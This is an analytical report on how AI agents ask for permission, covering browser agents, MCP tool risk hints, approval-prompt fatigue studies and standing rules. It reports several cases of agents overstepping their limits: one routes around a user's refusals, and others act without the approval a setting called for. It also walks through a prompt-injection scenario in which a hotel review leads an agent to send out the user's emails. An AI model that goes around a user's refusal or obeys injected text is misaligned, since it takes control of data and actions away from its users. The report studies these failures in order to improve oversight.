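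Suppose a user asks for the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on 12 March. The agent compares fares on one site, opens the airline's site, signs in to the user's account there, enters passenger details including a passport number, accepts the airline's terms and pays. The table applies each company's published rules to those steps.

| Step | Claude in Chrome, Auto in the Cowork panel (November 2026) | Chrome auto browse (July 2026) | ChatGPT cloud browser, default settings (November 2026) |
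|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May ask a question, then begins | User reviews a plan | Begins |
| Open the two sites | Reviewer checks; usually no prompt | Chrome checks; usually no prompt | Asks about each new site |
| Sign in | Can use an existing login; asks before entering sensitive information | Asks before using the password manager | User fills in a secure form |
| Enter passenger details | Asks about sensitive details; may not handle sensitive ID data | Aims to ask before submitting the form | No specific stop in OpenAI's guide |
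| Accept terms | No specific stop in Anthropic's guide | User takes over | Should ask if this creates a legal commitment |
| Pay | Prohibited; the user pays | User takes over | Asks in the chat, then may pay if the site supports it |

In Claude's Manual mode, the user could be asked to approve every field in the passenger form, or could allow the whole site at the first prompt. In Skip mode, the ban on purchases should still stop Claude at the payment page.

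If the agent has chosen 12 April by mistake, a user of Claude or Gemini will probably see the date on the airline's checkout page, because they have to complete the payment themselves. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat, where the user will catch the error only if the message or a screenshot includes the date, or if they open the browser to check. OpenAI's arrangement saves the user a step, but they may be approving the agent's account of the booking without seeing the booking itself.

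None of the three would necessarily stop for an error that costs money but doesn't look like a commitment, such as overlooking a cheaper fare or adding a suitcase. The user would have to notice it at checkout. If the airline already has the user's card on file, even the payment may be hard to spot, because the button that charges the card might just read "Continue".

Changing a booking is harder to classify than making one. If the user asks to move a flight to a cheaper day, the agent might cancel the old ticket first. Anthropic's ban on purchases may not cover the cancellation, and its examples of permanent deletion are emails, files, messages and emptying the trash. Google's "modifying your data" and OpenAI's "hard to reverse" are broad enough to cover it, provided the model works out what the button does before pressing it.

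## Who judges the risk of a third-party tool?

An airline could spare the agent this guesswork by offering it a tool called `cancel_booking`, with a written description of what the tool does. MCP lets companies offer such tools, and many do. In July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The harness can then use the tool's name and description instead of a position on a screen, although a stranger may have written both.

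### Author, host and user

Under MCP, a server's author lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The host, the application the user runs (such as Claude or Codex), passes this list to the model. The host also determines whether each call runs immediately or only after the user approves it.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its page on tools, *Tools* (2026), says that hosts "SHOULD" keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, so a host that never asks the user anything can still comply with MCP.

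Being able to deny a call also protects users less than being asked about it. A settings menu that lets users block a tool gives them that ability, but it helps only if they think to use it beforehand. The protocol's maintainers separately recommend confirmation prompts, especially for sensitive operations. They also recommend showing users a tool's inputs before the host sends them, so that users can notice if private data is about to be sent. Both recommendations are again marked "SHOULD". Servers, by contrast, "MUST" check their inputs and control access, though a host has no easy way to confirm that a stranger's server does either.

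The advice on approval has not changed since the November 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the differences between the two versions, which mostly concern connections and authorisation. In one change that affects what users see, a server can now respond to a tool call by requesting more information, such as a username, and the host sends the call again with the answer. In a single task, the user may then see both the host's request to approve an action and a request for data worded by the server's author.

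### Four hints about risk

A tool's author can also attach tool annotations, which MCP has included since March 2025. Four of them describe risk. The table is based on *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

| Hint | What it tells the host | Assumed if the author leaves it out | What a host may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool changes anything | It changes things | Skip the prompt for a read-only tool |
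| Destructive | Whether a change can destroy something or only add to it | It can destroy | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating the same call is safe | Repeating is not safe | Retry a failed call, if repeating is safe |
| Open-world | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints should get the strictest treatment. In practice, many servers omit them, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

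The open-world hint is the hardest to apply because "outside" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own computer, depending on where the server runs. The hint still matters after a call, because the result may contain text that an outsider wrote.

Even when a tool's author sets the hints honestly, they can miss some risks. The airline's `cancel_booking` tool would count as destructive, but a `buy_ticket` tool only adds a booking, so its author could fairly mark it as non-destructive. None of the four hints covers spending money. A host that prompted only for destructive tools would ask the user before cancelling a £40 ticket but not before buying a £900 one.

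In March 2026, hosts most often used the hints to decide whether to show an approval prompt. For example, Codex asks before it calls a tool marked as destructive. But no host showed the hints in its prompts or let users filter tools by them, so a user could answer a prompt without learning that the tool's author had marked it as destructive. The closest thing to a filter was GitHub's read-only mode for its own server, which about 17% of that server's users had turned on.

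### Whether to believe the author

A tool's developer knows best what it does, but may have a reason to understate its risks. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires hosts to treat such labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The *ToolAnnotationsSchema* documentation in the protocol's TypeScript kit tells hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

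MCP's designers disagreed about whether such hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display name. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. According to the March 2026 post, Hosmer's rule is too strict for display names, because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen.

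Hosmer seems to be right about the four risk hints. A host could safely rely on a warning from an unknown author, since a dishonest author has little reason to exaggerate a tool's dangers. But the warning adds nothing if the host applies the defaults, which are already the worst case. Only a reassuring hint could change what such a host does, and the host can't rely on one from an unknown author. The hints become useful once the host has some other reason to trust the server, for example because the user's own company runs it.

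The specification doesn't define what makes a server trusted. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most hosts trust a server once the user installs it. The user therefore makes the main decision about risk before seeing any of the server's tools in use. That decision also covers any tools the server can add later.

Anthropic calls a link to an outside service a connector. In one set-up that Anthropic describes in undated documentation, every tool from a connector the user has added starts at "Ask each time". The user can then allow or block individual tools, or skip approvals for the whole connector. Anthropic advises skipping approvals only for connectors from developers the user trusts.

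Companies can take the decision away from individual users. According to Anthropic's connector guide, as of 2 December 2026, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can set a tool, or a whole category such as write and delete tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Members can't override a restriction. Anthropic's training material points out that blocking the write and delete tools makes a connector read-only. This works only if the tools are sorted correctly, and the sorting probably relies at least partly on hints from the tools' developers. A delete tool labelled read-only could end up in the wrong category.

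A second limit, which doesn't depend on labels, is that Claude normally inherits the user's permissions in the connected service, so it can't delete a file the user couldn't delete. An account with read-only access therefore gives firmer protection than a read-only hint. For a guarantee, the protocol's maintainers advise using network controls or a sandbox.

### The proposals for new hints

By March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. GitHub and OpenAI staff jointly wrote the draft on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. A second draft proposed a fuller set of labels for company policies and user interfaces. The other three were at an earlier stage, and each proposed a single label: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

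Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, questioned an early version of the second draft because it wasn't clear what a host would do differently on seeing the labels. The maintainers now suggest asking that about every proposal, and also asking whether a label is useful only if it is true. If so, they think the rule belongs in software that can enforce it.

An interest group took up the proposals in April. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lets the group make recommendations but not change the specification. Its agenda includes the drafts on trust and on fuller labels, a draft on checks before a tool runs, and whether tools should label their results as well as themselves. Labeling each result could be more precise, since the same email search may return a colleague's note or a stranger's message.

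None of the annotation proposals was on the Model Context Protocol list of accepted and final proposals on 26 November 2026, and they may have a long wait. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, gives 30 March 2027 as the due date for the next specification and does not list risk hints for tools as a priority. Older proposals also need a sponsor before their next formal review. Work outside the priorities can still be accepted, but the maintainers expect it to wait longer and need a stronger case.

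The roadmap also covers separate labels that describe a piece of content's intended audience and priority. Most developers have not adopted them, and the maintainers are considering dropping them if they don't prove useful. The maintainers could also drop new risk hints if authors don't fill them in or hosts don't act on them.

### Three safe tools in one session

A hint describes one tool, but the danger can come from several tools together. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, so an attacker who controls some of the untrusted content may be able to get the agent to send them the private data. Researchers have demonstrated such a theft with a calendar event, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code.

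Suppose a user connects three tools from three different servers. One searches their mailbox, one reads web pages and one sends messages. The user asks the agent to find a hotel booking in the mailbox, check the hotel's website for parking, and message the details to a colleague.

All three authors have labelled their tools honestly. The email search and the web reader are read-only. The messaging tool is not read-only, but it is non-destructive because sending a message deletes nothing. A host that asks for approval only before using destructive tools would run the whole task without asking the user.

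Suppose a guest review on the hotel's website contains a prompt injection designed to obtain the user's recent emails. If the model follows it, the email tool finds the emails and the messaging tool sends them to the attacker, each working as its label describes.

| Tools in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email search | Yes | Yes, since strangers can email the user | No |
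| Web reader and messaging | Only what the user types or attaches | Yes | Yes |
| Email search and web reader | Yes | Yes | Yes, because a page request can carry data |
| Email search and messaging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing the web reader wouldn't make the session safe, because an injection can also arrive by email. Removing the messaging tool wouldn't be enough either, because the web reader sends a request to each site it reads, and that request can carry information out. A host that automatically approves read-only tools would allow both the email reader and the web reader.

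The email tool's author can't know which other tools a user will install. The user chose all three, but perhaps months apart and for unrelated reasons. Only the host has the full list of installed tools when a call arrives, so it is best placed to spot the combination.

A host could keep a record of what has entered the session. Once the agent had read a web page or an email from outside, the host would ask the user before any call that could send data out, even if a standing rule allowed it. One idea in the Model Context Protocol post is to label tools that handle untrusted data, so that the host can detect when to become stricter. In the hotel example, the prompt would show an unfamiliar recipient and a message full of the user's emails, and the user would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

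The drawback is that the harmless version of the task would trigger the same prompt, as would most sessions that involve email, so users would soon see it many times a day. A narrower option is to let the messaging tool reach only colleagues. This closes that route out without a prompt but does nothing about the web reader. The user could also check the parking in a separate session with no access to the mailbox, which is safer but requires the user to anticipate the problem.

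### What five commercial agents did

Because MCP leaves the decision to hosts, users depend on how the hosts behave. Michael and Roesner examined five agents from two companies in late May and early June 2026. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They set tasks, repeated them under each available setting, withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

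| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, needs approval or blocked, for each tool | "Needs approval" did not always produce a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, when asked | No way to withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking |
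| Codex | An approval setting for the session | The automated reviewer was clearly labelled, but the user couldn't turn it on for some tools and off for others |

Claude created an email draft without asking, under the "Needs approval" setting. The researchers reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They don't give a rate, so it isn't clear how often an ordinary user would encounter it. A user who wanted a prompt every time had no setting for that, because the other two choices were to always allow the tool or to block it.

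In Cowork, a new session started without the permissions of earlier ones. But earlier sessions stayed in the app's history, and each still had access to its folder when reopened, although the on-screen warning suggested otherwise. A user who let Cowork delete files one afternoon could reopen that session weeks later, and it would still have permission. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to end this access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

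ChatGPT asked for approval before using Gmail in chat mode but not in agent mode, where it reached the same account through a browser. But OpenAI's automated checks sometimes made ChatGPT stricter. In chat mode, it refused to send an email worded like a prompt injection, even though the user had asked it to.

Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents tend towards two extremes: frequent prompts, or a model that decides with little explanation. They compared the products with 21 research systems published between 2024 and 2026 that let users have their own permission policies, and looked for three qualities:

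- **Little work for the user.** Twelve systems had this. Most let people write rules in ordinary language or predicted the rules from the task.
- **Precisely defined rules.** Eleven expressed policies in a formal system, for example by marking data as private and restricting where it can go.
- **Predictable enforcement.** In twelve, ordinary code or the user decided whether a call broke the rules, not a model.

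No system had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and most of the commercial products did this better. The researchers also disagreed about whether to trust tool authors, much as MCP's designers had. Six systems treated third-party tools as possible attackers, while three explicitly trusted the companies that provide them. The survey compares designs as their authors described them, and 12 of the 21 papers were preprints, so it doesn't show how well any of the systems would work for real users.

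### What the vendors have changed

Anthropic still offered the same three connector settings on 2 December 2026, but its guide now also directs users to a way to make Claude ask before each use of a particular connector tool, in chat and in Cowork. This appears to add the option that was missing in June, but also suggests that "Needs approval" alone still doesn't guarantee a prompt.

The permission mode also affects the result. According to *Modes and Governance*, a third-party training page from August 2026, a tool set to "Needs approval" triggers a prompt in Manual mode. Hartherz (2026), in *Claude*, a developer's note on connector settings, warns that in auto mode the same setting amounts to permission. Mistakes can also be more serious than they were in June. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported in August that Claude could send messages from a user's account, and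 an unwanted email is much harder to take back than a draft.

OpenAI has since retired agent mode. With the cloud browser's default settings, a user in November 2026 would normally get a prompt before ChatGPT opened Gmail for the first time.

A setting in one host may also have no effect in another. Hartherz noted in July that the connector permissions applied to Claude's website and desktop app but not to Claude Code in the terminal. A user who had blocked a delete tool in the app could connect the same service to Claude Code and find the tool available there.

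## What do approval prompts ask of people, and how do people answer?

A host that honours its "Needs approval" setting has only put a prompt on the screen. The protection comes from the answer, and a click on "yes" can mean very different things. Take the command to delete the archive folder again. The user's approval is a real decision only if five conditions hold:

1. The user is present. They see the prompt before the command runs, and no earlier setting has answered it for them.
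2. They read it, including the part of the command that names the folder.
3. They understand the effect. Here that means knowing that the folder holds a client's survey data and that no other copy exists.
4. They know whether the action fits the task. Only they can say whether they meant "clean up the old files" to cover the archive.
5. They can refuse at a tolerable cost. If "no" stalls an hour of work, or brings the same question back in another form, many people will say yes.

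All five conditions have to hold at once. Someone who met each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five only about a third of the time.

The best reason to ask users for approval is that they know what they meant. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no model can resolve some ambiguous requests, because only the user has the missing information. They add that an attacker who can fool the acting model may also be able to fool a second model that checks it. In their view, a user who approves an action states their intent directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

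Wang and colleagues also think the present arrangement works badly. Of the 21 agent systems they surveyed as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. They ran no user study, but in their judgement these prompts burden the user more than the other two common controls, written policies and limits on what the agent can reach. A request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code, and users become what Wang and colleagues call "OK-button machines". This weakens their own argument for asking people, because a click shows what the user wants only if the user has thought about the question, and that becomes less likely as the prompts add up.

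### What the user can learn from a prompt

Zhong and colleagues traced 105 file-damage reports partly to the user. In 80 of them, the user had turned prompts off, so nobody was present to decide. In the 31 with uninformative prompts, the user could answer but couldn't tell what the command would do. At least six reports involved both problems.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of an uninformative prompt from Codex. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed a short shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for the result. The user had to work through these four operations to find out that the script would change only one word. The user could also choose not to be asked again about the editing command, which can change any file it is given.

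Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains, though it looks like routine installation. The prompt doesn't show the script, so a user could read every character of the prompt and still not know what they were approving.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests this problem by pairing each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and command but uses a harmless tool. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two apart, so approving both lets a harmful action through and refusing both blocks a legitimate one. The paper's proposed system runs each command first and bases its decision on what the command did. It blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

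Zhong and colleagues take a similar approach with YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of the files the agent has added, modified, renamed or deleted. For the archive folder, that list would be far more useful than the delete command. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS, as often as without it, and the user had to step in less often. But holding back changes doesn't stop an agent from reading secrets, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

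Current products mostly ask beforehand, and a wrong answer is often hard to repair. In the damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the loss was reversible, 40% of losses were permanent, 29% took substantial effort to reverse and 31% were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed in a minute, so the 40% likely overstates how often mistakes are permanent. Users also didn't always notice the harm in time to act. In the cases where it was known when or whether they noticed, most did so immediately, but in 10% they noticed only later and in 8% they never did.

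### The cost of saying no

Even a user who understands a prompt may find it hard to refuse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they answer permission requests. One said that careful review defeats the purpose of having an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they wouldn't read anything if they had three hours to a deadline.

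Users can't always tell what a refusal achieves. One practitioner was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. Eventually the prompts stopped, but the agent kept working. The practitioner thought the agent had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with them.

Agents are designed to look for another route when a user blocks one, and often that is what the user wants. If the user refuses a command because it is clumsy, a neater one is welcome. But if they refuse because they don't want the agent to touch their passwords, a different command that reaches the same passwords is worse than the original, since the user believes they have already ruled that out. A plain "no" button doesn't record whether the user is refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend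 that vendors let users make that distinction.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are reviewing prompts carelessly. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those 10 will approve 99%, which is higher than the rate Anthropic treats as a warning sign. Users also refuse harmless actions, for example because they would rather do something another way, and this makes the rate harder to interpret.

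| User | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Other prompts refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches every danger, and turns down some harmless actions | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Misses every danger, and turns down some harmless actions | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Never reads anything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Two of these users have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and the other stops none. The share of prompts a user refuses is *dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*, where *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous prompts the user refuses and *f* is the share of harmless prompts the user refuses. Anthropic's figure puts this share at 3%, but calculating *c* from it also requires *d* and *f*.

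The approval rate rose from 93% to 97% in five months, so the refusal rate fell by more than half. This change is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but the models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

Anthropic's comparison with plans seems more informative at first. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are quite willing to say no. A plan meets several of the five conditions better than a command does. It is in ordinary language, and the user has just described the task, so they can easily judge whether the plan matches it. It also comes before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes little effort and the agent can simply revise it.

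But a plan also contains more to object to. If, for illustration, a plan has sixteen steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they will reject the whole plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>). The steps of a real plan aren't independent, but the gap between Anthropic's figures of 39% and 3% doesn't by itself show that users pay more attention to plans than to commands.

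### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

An experiment can measure people's attention to approval prompts only if the right answers are known in advance. Anthropic commissioned such an experiment and published it in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

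Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
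| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' miss rate was therefore 86.4%. With this many people, chance could move the figure by only about two percentage points either way.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If either a tester's refusal or the reviewer model's block had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less alarming. A user who saw only a few doubtful cases a day might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

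Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized the position of the planted command. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the drop may reflect who was still answering prompts by then rather than a change in any one person.

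Fatigue also can't be the main reason so few testers refused the command. Even early on, about five in six approved it. If the early refusal rate had held throughout, roughly 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Spacing prompts out or shortening sessions would address the smaller part of the problem.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic paid for the experiment and used it to support a product decision, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it. Its article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Willison, who has long criticised the security of coding agents, accepted the main conclusion the day after publication. He called confirmation fatigue real and agreed that the automated reviewer is better than constant prompts, but he pointed to the 11% of commands it would have let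 through. He asked for independent confirmation only of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

The test environment could have made the testers either more or less careful. They had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. A developer working on a company's live database has more reason to be careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a command that the agent had no reason to run should have stood out.

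Each tester saw only one planted command. This keeps the experiment realistic, because dangerous prompts are rare in ordinary work and a user who met one every few minutes would start looking for them. But it also means that the 13.6% catch rate doesn't show how individuals differ. Everyone might catch about one danger in seven, or a seventh of people might read every prompt while the rest read none. These possibilities call for different remedies, because in the second case an employer could assign approvals to the people who read carefully.

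Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers, or the reviewer on these sessions, refused harmless commands. This matters because a reviewer could have caught all 1,053 by refusing every command.

People can do much better under other conditions. In the online study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones, but they read plain-language descriptions and answered only 18 prompts, 7 of them for out-of-scope actions. So 13.6% is probably a fair guide to how people do when rare dangers appear as shell commands in a long run of routine ones, as they usually do in coding agents, but it isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

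### An older problem

Researchers saw the same pattern in security warnings long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid limited attention to Android permission requests and often didn't understand them. Repeated exposure to warnings reduced attention further, an effect psychologists call habituation. Research on automation also found that people monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with something else, as most developers are while an agent runs.

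Wang and colleagues cite browser warnings about untrustworthy connections as a case where better design helped. Most users once ignored these warnings, but more people heeded them after designers simplified the wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic where they could. Designers can refine each warning because a browser shows the same few to everyone. An agent's prompts are harder to improve this way because the agent composes a new command for each situation, and the user has to judge both what the command does and whether it belongs to the task.

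Fatigue can also lead people to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reported that as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Zhong and colleagues describe the same thing happening to sandboxes. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, some harnesses ask whether to run the command again outside it. After enough of these prompts, users turn off the sandbox, which had protected them without needing their attention.

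### What developers say they do

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
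| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

These answers are hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved. Nearly half of the respondents said they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Among respondents, 76.6% also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A planted dangerous command should have been unexpected, and would often have involved one of those actions.

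Where a survey and an observed choice conflict, the observed choice is better evidence of what people do at the prompt, because people generally report the habits they mean to have. But the experiment doesn't prove that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves, since it tested different people in a different situation. The respondents were volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, who may care about permissions more than most people. Some may also read carefully without understanding what they read. Of the respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial or no understanding.

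*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approve each of seven kinds of action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. These approvals matter because a code review can't reveal everything an agent did. If an agent reads a password file and sends the contents elsewhere while fixing a bug, the finished code may look perfect.

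Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who approve loosely may run into more problems, or may be franker about their habits, and presumably awareness itself doesn't make people careless. Still, the result gives little reason to think that telling users about the risks will make them read the prompts.

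Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, less often approved destructive commands, changes to live systems or access to sensitive data without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs give people something concrete to check. This is consistent with the argument for showing users an action's effects as well as its command, although people who inspect diffs may just be more careful overall.

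Even people who check an agent's work can miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) observed 36 people as they oversaw agents' work. When they missed a hidden defect, they had still tested the code and looked over its results, but not in a way that could reveal the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They were checking finished work, not answering approval prompts, but the result is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how well they review.

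### Watching instead of approving

Approving actions one at a time is only part of how people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A user who approves every prompt with little thought may still set good limits or review the result carefully.

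Usage data show that people use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

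Anthropic interprets more automatic approval as a change in how people supervise the agent, rather than a sign that they have stopped supervising it. In its view, new users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction whoever supervises them. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved each action only because they hadn't yet changed the setting. Software is also unusually easy to supervise without watching each step, since people can run it and compare versions before releasing it, whereas checking work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it.

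Claude classified the reasons people gave in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and they had little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent seem to interrupt mostly to steer it. This is useful and will sometimes stop an out-of-scope action early, but a rising interruption rate isn't evidence that users catch dangerous actions.

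Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester experiment supports this objection. For Anthropic, the important thing is that people are in a position to intervene. But the hardest condition for intervening is having enough time. A user has minutes to stop an agent that is taking the wrong approach to a bug, but a command that deletes the archive folder may finish in less than a second, before anyone watching could read it.

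## What happens when users decide in advance?

A deletion that takes less than a second can be prevented only before it starts. A user who doesn't want to answer a prompt every time can set a standing rule instead. Users often create such a rule when they want to get past one prompt and pick an option that also covers later requests. How much the rule permits depends on which actions it covers and how long it lasts.

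### How one answer becomes a rule

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test` in Anthropic's example from late October 2026, the second option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk makes the approval cover every variation of the test command, and Claude Code saves it as an allow rule in a settings file. If the approved line chains several commands, one click can save up to five rules.

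Claude Code offers this lasting approval only when the permission prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Users who write their own rules don't have that protection, although Claude Code warns them at startup about some risky patterns.

According to OpenAI's *Rules* as of May 2026, when a user adds a command to the allow list in Codex, Codex saves a rule in the user's own settings, not the project's. An approval given in a practice project can therefore also apply in one that holds customer data. The rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Codex may suggest a rule that covers every command beginning with the same words, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it.

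OpenCode, another coding agent, sets the breadth of a lasting approval for the user. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven agents, describes a built-in list of about 130 entries that determines how many words of a command the approval keeps. For git it keeps two, so a user who chooses to always allow a commit gets a rule for `git commit *` and not for every git command.

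Permission for a site or a folder can also be broader or narrower than it sounds. A Claude Code rule for a website covers pages that Claude opens with its fetch tool, but an approved shell command may still reach other sites. Adding a folder makes nearly every file in it readable without a prompt.

A user's answer about one file can determine access to most of the computer. In the November 2026 version of auto mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time Claude's file tools read a file outside the working folders. One of the four answers allows all such reads from then on, and another blocks them in every later session. The other two apply only to that file.

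| Decision | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command (Claude Code) | Commands that match the saved text | Until someone removes the rule, in that repository |
| Lasting approval of file edits (Claude Code) | Further edits | Until the session ends |
| Extra folder (Claude Code) | Reading its files; edits follow the permission mode | One session, or permanently if a settings file lists it |
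| Command added to the allow list (Codex) | Matching commands, outside the sandbox | Until someone removes the rule, in all the user's projects |
| "Don't push", typed in the chat (Claude Code's auto mode) | Whatever the automated reviewer takes it to mean | Until the user lifts it or the message drops out of the conversation |

Unlike a standing rule, the instruction in the last row can stop applying partway through a session. Anthropic explains that the automated reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so it can miss the instruction once Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything the user needs to guarantee.

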